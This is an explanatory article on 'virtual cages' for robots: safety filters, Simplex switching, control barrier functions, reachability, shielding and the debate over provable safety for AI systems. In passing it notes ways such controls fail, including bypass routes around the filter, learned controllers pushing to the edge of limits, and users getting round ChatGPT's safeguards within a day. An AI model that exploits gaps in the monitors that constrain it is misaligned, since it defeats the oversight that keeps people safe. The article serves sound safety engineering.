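# Virtual cages for robots: enforcing outside limits on learned behaviour

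## What a virtual cage is and how it works

A virtual cage is a set of limits on where a robot may go, how fast or forcefully it may move, or when and under what conditions it may run. Something other than the robot's learned controller enforces them. A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that chooses the robot's movements (research papers call it a policy). "Virtual cage" is not a standard term, but engineers have worked on such mechanisms for decades under other names, in aircraft and cars as well as robots.

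The older arrangement is a steel fence around the robot arm, with a switch on the gate that stops the arm when somebody opens it. If a bug in the program sends the arm swinging the wrong way, the fence still protects workers outside it. But Liu and Tomizuka (2017) wrote in *Towards intelligent industrial co-robots* that metal cages limit a production line's productivity and flexibility, and that attention had turned to removing them so that people and robots could work together. Even the newest robots have often started out behind a fence. Axios' *Why robots need fences* reported in 2025 that manufacturers were testing humanoid robots inside factory cages. Melonee Wise, chief product officer at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the tests had to stay there until the robots were safe around workers.

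A virtual cage replaces the physical fence around a robot. A steel fence stops an arm without measuring where it is, but a virtual cage has to measure the arm's position, predict what the robot is about to do, and stop it in time.

### The parts

The designer begins with an allowed region, which is the set of states the robot may be in. A state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one instant. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small vehicle on a race track as its running example. The vehicle's state has five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. The allowed region contains every state in which the vehicle is on the track, moves at between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, and turns no faster than 60 degrees a second.

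A robot can be in the allowed region and still be unable to avoid leaving it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car is still in the allowed region because it has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time to avoid the wall. A safe set excludes such states. If *C* is the allowed region, a set *S* inside *C* is a safe set if, from every state in *S*, at least one sequence of commands that the motors can carry out keeps the robot in *S* from then on. The definition requires the robot to stay in *S*, not just in *C*, so that such a sequence also exists from whatever state it reaches next.

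The monitor measures the robot's state, reads the learned controller's command, and checks whether that command would keep the robot in the safe set. If it would, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor overrides it. A monitor that can change or replace commands in this way is called a safety filter. Some filters switch to a simple, trusted fallback such as braking, while others compute the permitted command nearest to the one the controller proposed. Hobbs and colleagues write the filter as a function that takes the state and the desired command and returns the command sent to the motors. The function doesn't depend on the controller's internal workings, so the same filter can work with a neural network, a hand-written program or a person with a joystick.

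The guarantee works by induction. The robot starts in the safe set, the filter passes only commands that keep it there, and the fallback keeps it there whenever a command fails the check, so the robot never leaves. Each premise can be false in practice. The robot may start outside the safe set, the monitor may measure the state wrongly, or the brakes may be weaker than the designer assumed.

A virtual cage also depends on the route commands take to the motors, which is easy to overlook. In an ordinary control loop, the controller drives the machine directly. The design in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) places the filter between the two, so the machine receives only the filter's output. If there is a second route, such as a maintenance mode that takes commands straight from the controller, the limits don't apply to commands sent that way.

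### Stopping before the wall

Suppose a wheeled robot is heading straight for a wall at 1 m/s. Its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², and they take effect 0.1 s after the monitor triggers them. The robot travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m during that delay. Braking from speed *v* at rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m. The robot therefore needs 0.35 m to stop, so the monitor must trigger the brakes while the robot is at least that far from the wall.

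In general, a robot at distance *d* from the wall, with delay *τ*, is in the safe set when

*vτ* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

and solving for the speed gives the fastest approach that still permits a stop:

*v*max = −*aτ* + √(*a*²*τ*² + 2*ad*)

With 0.20 m left, the top safe speed is about 0.72 m/s. A robot moving at 1 m/s at that distance can no longer stop in time, even though it hasn't touched anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a case with no delay and a braking rate of 1, where the top safe speed is √(2*d*).

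The condition allows the robot to approach the wall if it moves slowly enough. At 0.1 m/s it needs little more than a centimetre to stop, so it can creep up and press a button on the wall. At 2 m/s it needs 1.20 m. The time between the monitor's checks adds to these distances. If the monitor checks twenty times a second, a robot at 1 m/s moves another 5 cm between checks, and the monitor has to brake early enough to cover that as well.

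All of this depends on the braking figure. On a slick floor where the same robot can brake at only 1 m/s², its stopping distance rises to 0.60 m. A monitor still set to act at 0.35 m would let it hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues write that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. One remedy they describe is to build a range of possible disturbances into the model.

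The safe set for a robot moving along a straight line can be written as one formula, but this is rarely possible for an arm with many joints or a walking humanoid. The alternative is to repeatedly simulate the fallback from the current state while the robot runs, and to check that the simulated robot stays in the allowed region until it reaches a condition the designer already knows is safe, such as standing still.

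### What makes the limit external

A cage's limits can be more or less separate from the learned controller. At the least, they sit in their own code, which engineers write by hand and can test by ordinary methods, even if it shares a computer and sensors with the controller. *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes a cage of this kind in a driving simulator. A neural network controlled the gas and brake pedals of a car following another on a highway, while a few rules used the time gap to the car ahead and the time to collision to set a minimum amount of braking. The pedal command was a single number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full gas). The car received the lower of the network's number and the cage's, so the cage could only add braking.

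That cage did not depend on the network's weights, but it relied on the distance to the car ahead, which was also used to compute one of the network's inputs. A wrong distance could therefore have caused errors in both at once. Separate sensors, such as a laser scanner that the learned controller doesn't use, guard against this kind of shared error. A monitor with its own processor and its own line to the brakes also keeps working when the main computer hangs.

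An instruction to the model does not count as external. In a seven-month trial of Google DeepMind's AutoRT system, with 53 robots in four office buildings, both sorts of safeguard were present, as OODAloop reported. A "Robot Constitution", a set of text prompts, told a language model to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and human operators had a physical kill switch. The prompts worked only so far as the model followed them. The force threshold needed no cooperation from the model, and it is the part of the set-up that fits the definition of a virtual cage. (The kill switch needs a person who is watching.)

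### Place, force and conditions

Limits differ in what the monitor has to measure. A spatial limit keeps the robot on one side of a line, for example, or keeps its gripper out of a box-shaped zone. The monitor has to measure the robot's position. If the zone moves with a person, it also has to measure the person's position, which is usually much harder.

Physical limits cap speed, force or energy, and they can work without a map. AutoRT's joint threshold is one example, and it applied in whichever office the robot was in. An energy limit makes the allowed speed depend on mass, because a moving body's kinetic energy is ½*mv*². If picking up a load doubles an arm's moving mass, its maximum allowed speed falls to about 71% of what it was.

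Operational limits determine whether the robot may run at all, given the place, time, weather and task. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operating domain. Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, Axios quoted Elon Musk as saying that the company would confine the cars to the parts of the city it considered safest and route them around intersections it was not highly confident about. The kinds of limit overlap here, because the geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, is a spatial limit based on a judgement about which streets the controller can handle. The fallback also depends on the kind of limit. A robot that nears a forbidden zone can brake, but one that presses too hard on someone's hand has to let go, and a taxi caught in sudden fog needs somewhere to pull over.

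### Why learned controllers raise the question

An engineer programs a conventional factory arm by listing its positions in order, and can tell from the program where the arm will go. Most robots in use still work this way. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million and describes the more versatile AI robots as "glitchy".

A learned controller has no such list of positions. Training adjusts its weights until its outputs fit the training examples, and an input unlike those examples can produce an unexpected output. In the driving experiment by Kuutti and colleagues, the car ahead never braked harder than 2 m/s² in the training data, but in the tests it braked at 3 to 6 m/s² about once an hour. The smaller of two networks began to slow down, as it should, and then accelerated into the car in front, crashing six times in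 ten hours of simulated driving. With the cage in place it did not crash at all, and the cage overrode it for only 14.4 seconds in total. The larger network, trained on the same data, never needed the cage, but an engineer could hardly have told the two apart by reading their weights. The experiment covered only forward collisions in a single simulated lane, so it shows how a cage works more reliably than how much one would help on a real road.

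Vision-language-action models are the learned controllers that now attract the most attention. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a Google model that expressed robot movements as text tokens. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output movements. The resulting model receives camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and usually the robot's own joint readings. For manipulation, it typically returns a chunk of several future actions. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Many compute only a few times a second, but smooth motion needs tens of commands a second, so the chunks supply the commands in between. For part of every chunk, the robot is therefore acting on an outdated image, and a faster monitor can interrupt the chunk midway.

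These models have improved quickly but unevenly. Google DeepMind announced its latest on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable. Humanoids running the model sorted car parts with 96% success in a Mercedes-Benz pilot, though this was one repetitive job and the figure is Google's own, reported in Russian by kv.by in *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to company results reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

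Small changes to a scene can affect a robot's performance more than the choice of task. Kadam and Parsa review tests in which two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark but fell to 0% when the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, did better and still scored 38% on one group of tasks. These tests did not measure harm, but they suggest that good behaviour in one arrangement of a room is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which would still make 100 mistakes a day. A cage does not prevent most of those mistakes, but it limits how far or fast the robot can move, or how much force it can apply, when it makes one.

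### Names in use

Several fields work on virtual cages, and they use different terms. Kuutti and colleagues use "safety cages" for code that keeps a network's output within a set of limits, which they call the "safe operational envelope". Control theorists prefer "safety filter", which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as a supervisory scheme that monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions to prevent catastrophic failures. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" for running an untrusted controller under a trusted monitor with a fallback, and they list many other names for it, including sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking.

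The Google patent *Virtual Safety Cages for Robotic Devices* (Kuffner and Anderson-Sprecher, 2016) uses the closest wording, but with a different meaning. Its "virtual safety cage" is the space a robot predicts it is about to move through. The robot can project this space onto the floor or send it to people's phones so that they keep clear. This warns people but does not by itself limit the robot.

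Experts disagree about how much to rely on enforced limits. Engineers who work on runtime assurance trust them because a small, fixed mechanism is far easier to verify than a learned controller. Researchers concerned with semantic hazards, the dangers that depend on what objects, people or instructions mean, argue that limits on position, speed and force will not stop a robot from handing someone a knife blade first. They want safeguards that take account of context. Others would build safety into the controller's training and the robot's body, so that the controller issues fewer dangerous commands and the robot does less damage when one gets through.

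## The case for trusting the boundary rather than the learned controller

Engineers who trust enforced limits argue first that a small rule is easier to check than a large model. A vision-language-action model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them and work out what the robot will do in every room it might enter. The rule that keeps a wheeled robot from hitting a wall is a single inequality in four quantities. An engineer can prove the rule correct on paper, a colleague can check the proof, and the code that applies the rule is short enough to test thoroughly. If every command must pass through that code before reaching the motors, nobody needs to understand the network to know that the robot will stop short of the wall.

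The guarantee also extends beyond the controller's usual behaviour. The designer proves that if the robot is in any state *x* inside the safe set *S*, the filter's output will keep it in *S*, whatever command *u* the controller proposes. The proof therefore still holds if the developer retrains the network, if a bug garbles the network's output, or if somebody types an instruction meant to make the robot ram a shelf. It no longer holds if somebody rewrites the filter, and it does not cover harm the robot can do inside the boundary.

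Testing gives a weaker kind of assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same, though a car with exactly that failure rate would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. The estimate may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Strictly, it also stops applying when the developer retrains the network, because the test covered only the old weights. Tests give even less assurance against people who deliberately try to cause failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

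Training a controller to avoid collisions by penalising them is difficult. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a network to steer a simulated two-joint arm past an obstacle to a target, and tried four sizes of penalty for hitting the obstacle. With the smallest penalty, the network never learned to avoid it. The highest-scoring strategy was to rush to the target for a bonus and risk hitting the obstacle, since a collision only ended the attempt and started a new one. With a penalty fifty times as large, the arm stayed near its starting position and did not pursue the targets. Two intermediate penalties earned similar scores, but one led to twice as many collisions as the other. Pham and colleagues thought that trial and error would probably produce a better reward. The network would still have to hit things many times while it learned, which makes this a poor way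 to train a real arm. Their network was tiny by current standards, so the collision counts are weak evidence about a modern controller, but designers who combine safety and progress in one score still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, introduced by Lui Sha and colleagues. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out a complicated new controller on a dangerous machine, or update one while the machine was running. The architecture has three parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A baseline controller, which engineers have proved safe, does the job less well or simply stops the robot. A decision module switches between the two.

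In each control cycle, the decision module reads the robot's state and the advanced controller's command, and predicts what state that command would leave the robot in by the next cycle. If the baseline controller could still keep the robot safe from there, the module sends the command to the motors. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over immediately, while it can still do so safely.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set that the baseline controller, once in charge, never lets the robot leave. This set is safe, but it is often not the largest safe set, because it depends on what the particular baseline controller can do. For example, if the baseline controller only brakes, a state in which the robot must swerve to avoid a box is not recoverable, even if the robot is able to swerve. Computing the next state exactly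 may take too long, so designers often shrink the recoverable set by a margin equal to the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the length of a cycle. They then switch to the baseline controller as soon as the robot leaves the smaller set.

Only the baseline controller and the decision module need certification. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that, with those two in place, the machine stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. The baseline can be very simple. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its baseline.

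The switch is harder to get right. Engineers have to design it anew for each machine, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the key challenge of the approach. If the rule switches too early, the robot rarely benefits from the advanced controller, and if it switches too late, the baseline can't save the robot. The handover can also be abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes smoothing it by sending the motors a weighted mix of the two commands and shifting the weights gradually. But the baseline's proof doesn't cover a mixed command, so the mixture needs its own safety argument.

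Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in the original scheme also keeps control permanently once it has taken over. A household robot that braked for a chair and never let its main controller drive again would be safe but not very useful. Phan and colleagues added a rule for handing control back, and they retrained the network during operation so that it would propose fewer unsafe commands. They tested this on a rover in a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas, which few engineers would retrain while it was running unless something else limited the insulin dose.

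### Control barrier functions

Simplex gives control to one controller or the other, while a control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the method into a practical tool for robots. The underlying mathematics goes back to a 1942 theorem by Mitio Nagumo on when the solution of a differential equation cannot leave a region.

The designer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then permits only commands for which

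*dh/dt* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the designer picks. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As *h* shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, and at *h* = 0 the condition becomes *dh/dt* ≥ 0, so *h* cannot fall any further. Solving the inequality gives *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)*e*^(−*αt*). If *h* starts above zero, it stays above zero.

If the filter can set a robot's speed directly and the robot approaches a wall at speed *v*, the gap *h* shrinks at that rate, so *dh/dt* = −*v* and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. With a gap of 0.3 m and *α* = 2 per second, the cap is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s, so the filter reduces a learned controller's command of 1.0 m/s to 0.6. The cap falls to 0.3 m/s at 15 cm and 0.1 m/s at 5 cm. If the controller keeps commanding 1.0 m/s, the gap shrinks from 30 cm to about 4 cm after one second and about half a centimetre after two, but it never reaches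 zero. More than half a metre from the wall, the filter leaves the 1.0 m/s command unchanged.

A robot that moves in several directions can meet the condition in many ways, and the filter picks the one closest to the controller's request. It solves a small optimisation in each cycle:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*des‖² subject to *dh/dt* ≥ −*αh*

where *u*des is the command the controller wants and *u* is the one the motors receive. Suppose the controller asks for 1.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it. The nearest permitted command is 0.6 m/s towards the wall and still 0.5 m/s along it, so the robot carries on past the wall at an angle. A braking fallback would have stopped it. In the usual robot models, *dh/dt* depends linearly on the command, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The filter that Pham and colleagues attached to their network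 solved a program of the same form for an industrial arm, with limits on the speed and position of its joints.

The value of *α* determines how late and how hard the robot slows down. A robot that follows the cap exactly decelerates at *α* times its speed. With *α* = 2, a robot moving at 1 m/s has to start slowing at 2 m/s² when it is 0.5 m from the wall. With *α* = 5, it can hold 1 m/s until it is 0.2 m away, but then it has to slow at 5 m/s². A robot with weak brakes can't slow that quickly, and the simple version of the filter doesn't account for this because it treats changes in speed as instantaneous.

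To include inertia, the designer subtracts the braking distance from the gap:

*h* = gap − *v*²/(2*a*)

where *a* is the hardest braking the robot can manage. Take *a* = 2 m/s² and ignore the delay before the brakes take effect. At 0.3 m from the wall and 1.0 m/s, *h* = 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the robot is inside the safe set, though only just. At the same distance and 1.2 m/s, *h* = 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06. The robot is now outside the safe set. It hasn't touched anything, and there are still 30 cm of clear floor in front of it, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 0.5 m/s.

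The filter now controls acceleration, and the barrier condition becomes a minimum braking rate of *a*(1 − *αh*/*v*). In the 1.0 m/s case, with *α* = 2, the robot must brake at 1.8 m/s² or more, out of a maximum of 2 m/s². At *h* = 0 it must brake fully. Below zero, the required rate exceeds what the brakes can supply, so the filter has to act before *h* becomes negative.

A good *h* is easy to find for a wall but hard to find for a cluttered room. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) notes that engineers therefore tend to use simple functions that rule out many safe states. The speed cap above is one example. At 0.3 m, it allows 0.6 m/s, though a robot with those brakes could safely move at almost 1.1 m/s. The paper also warns that the filter and the controller can conflict and leave the robot stuck. If a wide box stands between the robot and its goal, and the controller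 only ever commands it to go straight ahead, the nearest permitted command may be to stand still.

### Reachability, backup plans and shields

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set, so the designer doesn't have to guess a function. The computer starts with the set of states in which the robot has already failed, such as by touching the wall. It adds every state from which all available commands lead into that set within one time step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the largest safe set. For the robot and the wall, these are the states where gap − *v*²/(2*a*) is at least zero. The designer can also have the computer assume that wind or a slope always pushes the robot in the worst direction.

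Calculating the boundary on a grid can take a lot of computing time and memory. With 100 grid points for each state variable, a robot described by its gap and speed needs 10,000 points. A race car with five state variables needs ten billion. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸, which no computer can store. Engineers get round this by splitting the machine into components or by looking only a short time ahead. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* works out a switching rule for each component from what that component may assume about the others. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* looks a short time ahead, running a reachability calculation on autonomous vehicles while they drive and using the result as the Simplex switching rule.

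A predictive filter avoids computing the safe set in advance. When the learned controller proposes a command, the filter simulates one step of it and then searches for a plan that would bring the robot from there to a safe resting condition. If it finds one, it lets the command through and stores the plan. Otherwise, the robot follows the plan stored in the previous cycle, which is still valid, so it always has a checked plan for reaching a safe resting condition.

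The planner that suggests these ways out doesn't have to be trustworthy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks made during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. If the planner is bad, the checks reject more of its plans and the aircraft spend more time following old ones, so performance suffers but the proof of safety still holds. However, the filter must finish its checks in every cycle, and it needs one valid plan before the robot first moves.

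Shielding applies the same idea to problems with a limited number of states and actions. Suppose a warehouse robot moves between the squares of a grid and must never run out of charge away from its charger. Before the robot starts work, a program goes through every combination of square and battery level and marks the moves that would still let the robot get back to its charger. During operation, the shield removes all other moves before the controller chooses. If the robot is six squares from the charger with enough charge for six moves, only moves towards the charger remain. With 400 squares and 50 battery levels, the table has 20,000 entries. If a second robot is added and the two have to be considered together, the table grows to 400 million entries.

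| Method | What the designer supplies | Work before operation | Work in each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A trusted baseline controller and a switching rule | A proof that the baseline works from every state the rule allows | A quick comparison, unless the rule itself needs a simulation |
| Control barrier function | A model of the robot and a function *h* | A proof that a permitted command always exists | A small quadratic program |
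| Reachability | A model and the worst disturbances | Very heavy; grows exponentially with the number of state variables | A table lookup |
| Predictive filter | A model and a resting condition known to be safe | Little | A simulation or planning problem, which must finish on time |
| Shielding | A finite list of states and actions, and a rule | Grows with the number of combinations | A table lookup |

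Designers often combine these methods because one can supply a part that another lacks. For example, reachability can produce the function *h* for a barrier filter, and a predictive filter can use a Simplex baseline as its plan.

### What the theorems assume

All five methods rest on the same kind of theorem: if the robot starts in the safe set and certain conditions hold, it never leaves. These conditions concern the robot's body, sensors and surroundings, not the network. This is much of the methods' appeal to engineers, who can measure a brake or a floor but have no comparable way to measure what a network will do in a room it wasn't trained on.

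One condition is a model of the robot's motion whose error has a known bound. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall under the barrier rule above, and a draught can push it closer at up to 0.1 m/s. The filter has to allow for the worst draught, so at 0.3 m from the wall the cap on approach speed drops from 0.6 to 0.5 m/s. At 5 cm the drone may not approach at all, and any closer it has to back away. If the draught can exceed the bound, the theorem no longer applies.

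The filter also needs the robot's state, either exactly or to within a stated error. If the measured gap may be 5 cm too large, the speed cap drops by another 0.1 m/s.

The motors and brakes must be strong enough to carry out at least one permitted command from every state in the safe set. Engineers call this actuator authority. In the example with inertia, full braking always satisfies the condition, so the requirement holds. It can fail when the designer adds a second limit, such as a maximum braking rate of 1 m/s² because the robot is carrying a tray of glasses. The robot can meet either limit alone. But at 0.3 m from the wall and 1.0 m/s, the barrier rule requires braking of at least 1.8 m/s², so no command meets both limits and the optimisation has no solution. The designer could have avoided this by computing the safe set with the gentler braking rate from the start. Otherwise, somebody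 has to decide in advance which limit the robot should break, knowing that it may spill the glasses or hit the wall.

Finally, the boundary has to be in the right place. If the map leaves out a glass door, the robot can drive into the door while *h* stays positive. The theorem still holds in that case, but it doesn't protect anyone standing behind the door.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look, because a capable controller pushes the robot towards the limit. If a developer rewards a robot for finishing quickly, the network may learn to run at the highest speed the filter permits, and the robot will spend much of its time at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model matters most. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a specification's measurable stand-in for harm can match people's judgement well in ordinary situations but diverge from it when an AI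 system optimises hard against that stand-in.

### Provable safety in the physical world

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this reasoning from single machines to powerful AI systems in general. The proposal relies on proofs being easy to check, even when they are very hard to find. One existing checker, written in 300 lines of Python, can verify any proof in standard mathematics. An untrusted AI system could therefore propose an action along with a proof that it is safe, and a small trusted device could check the proof before anything moves. The paper calls such devices provable contracts. They are virtual cages with a proof checker as the monitor, and the paper names drones and robots among the machines they could govern.

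Their ambitions go well beyond a cage, though. They expect most of the powerful systems people eventually deploy not to be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. AI would help discover the algorithms, and engineers would run them as conventional code with proofs attached. Robotics has so far moved towards larger networks instead.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The argument is sound for a mathematical description of a machine, but the description may leave out physical effects such as worn gears and slipping wheels. Their open problems include working out how far a physical device can depart from its description and turning that into a practical bound on what the device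 will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. For a driverless car, they propose a full set of rules for situations the designers have modelled and a smaller core set for everything else. Onboard monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

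They acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the model, and they give a simple formula for how model errors weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. For a robot running at twenty steps a second, an eight-hour shift has 576,000 steps. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guaranteed probability of a safe shift is only 56%. At one in a billion, it is 99.94%. The real odds may be much better, since most model errors hurt nobody, but the proof doesn't establish that.

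Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the whole programme is far too optimistic, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the physical world is not one. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification on its landing software, but the result covered only faults inside the program, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave the other four-fifths. He adds that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would already be selling drones with one.

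He also objects that, even with a flawless proof about a machine, nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. For a caged robot, the equivalent would be a worn brake pad.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Her robot example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis player, which its developers trained in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between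 the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. They approximated this with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to win some of its matches against people. Ammann concedes that the approximation has no certified error bound, but suggests that a monitor could detect when real bounces departed from the simulated ones and switch to a backup controller.

In a comment on Dickson's post, Martinez Suñe made a narrower correction. Dickson had described the researchers as promising a failure rate of zero, but the framework doesn't depend on that, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. The correction accurately describes the view of Dalrymple and colleagues, but it fits Tegmark and Omohundro less well, since they write of machines that physically can't commit a violation.

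Ammann's answer works well for walls and brakes. A designer who doesn't know a floor's exact friction can measure the worst patch and use that figure everywhere. It works less well for people. A model can represent a person as able to walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, which is sound as long as nobody runs. With the brakes and delay from the stopping-distance example, a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.6 seconds and 0.35 m to stop. The person could cover 1.2 m in that time, so the robot has to start braking when anyone comes within 1.55 m. That rule is reasonable in a quiet warehouse, but it would leave the robot hardly moving in a kitchen with two people cooking.

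With this sort of trouble in mind, one commenter on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be both feasible and useful. The same commenter thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anybody who believed they had a guarantee. The second complaint is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, and a monitor that checks those assumptions helps make the guarantee worth having. The monitor must detect a failed assumption in time, and the backup controller needs a model too, although a cruder one with fewer assumptions may be enough.

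On the narrower question of cages for robots, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Dickson expects formal verification to help make drones and driverless cars safer, through proofs computed on board about the vehicle's approximate model of its surroundings. A barrier filter provides that kind of assurance. The two sides still disagree about how much of the world a designer can get into the model, which becomes harder the more a rule depends on meaning. Checking whether a gripper is on the right side of a plane takes one line of arithmetic. But Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of safety by specification are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

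Ammann similarly thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific understanding, such as managing electrical grids, much better than problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet household robots are among the worked examples in the paper she wrote with Dalrymple. The specification there is that the robot must move safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them, but it doesn't show how a designer would write that as a set of states.

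## Boundaries already in use: factories, drones, surgery, aircraft and driverless cars

Nobody has yet defined "no harm to people" as a set of states, but engineers have enforced narrower limits on working machines for decades. Few of those machines have learned controllers. A fixed program drives most factory arms, and a person steers the drone or holds the surgical saw. A good record with people and fixed programs is only partial evidence that limits will work on a learned controller. In theory the difference should hardly matter, because a filter treats a command the same way whatever its source, but a network rewarded for speed may learn to operate at the edge of the limits in a way that a person or a fixed program doesn't.

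### Factory arms

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell around it and the job it does there. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the second edition of Part 2 in February 2025. This edition absorbed much of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for people and robots sharing a workspace (ISO, 2016).

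The simplest limits in such a cell concern only the arm. A safety controller, separate from the program that plans the motion, reads the joint positions through two channels that check each other. An engineer enters the permitted range of each joint, the planes the tool may not cross and a maximum speed. If the arm breaks any of these limits, the controller stops it. When somebody stands beside the arm to teach it a movement, the tool may travel at no more than 250 mm/s, which usually gives the person time to step back.

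Limits that take account of people are more complicated. The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. The robot can stay stopped while the person is there, the person can guide it by hand, the robot can keep its distance, or the designer can limit its power and force so that contact does not injure the person. Keeping a distance, called speed and separation monitoring, is the closest of the four to a virtual cage that moves with the person.

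The cell has to maintain a protective separation distance. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a test protocol from a European robot-safety project, repeats the definition in ISO/TS 15066: the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. It can be fixed, or it can vary as the robot and the person move. For steady speeds and even braking, the formula is

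*S* = *v*H(*T*R + *T*S) + *v*R*T*R + ½*v*R*T*S + *C* + *Z*S + *Z*R

*v*H is the speed at which the person approaches the robot, and *v*R is the speed at which the robot approaches the person. *T*R is the time the system takes to react, and *T*S is the time the robot then takes to stop. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor's detection zone before the sensor registers it. *Z*S and *Z*R cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The specification uses integrals instead of the first three products because speeds change during a stop.

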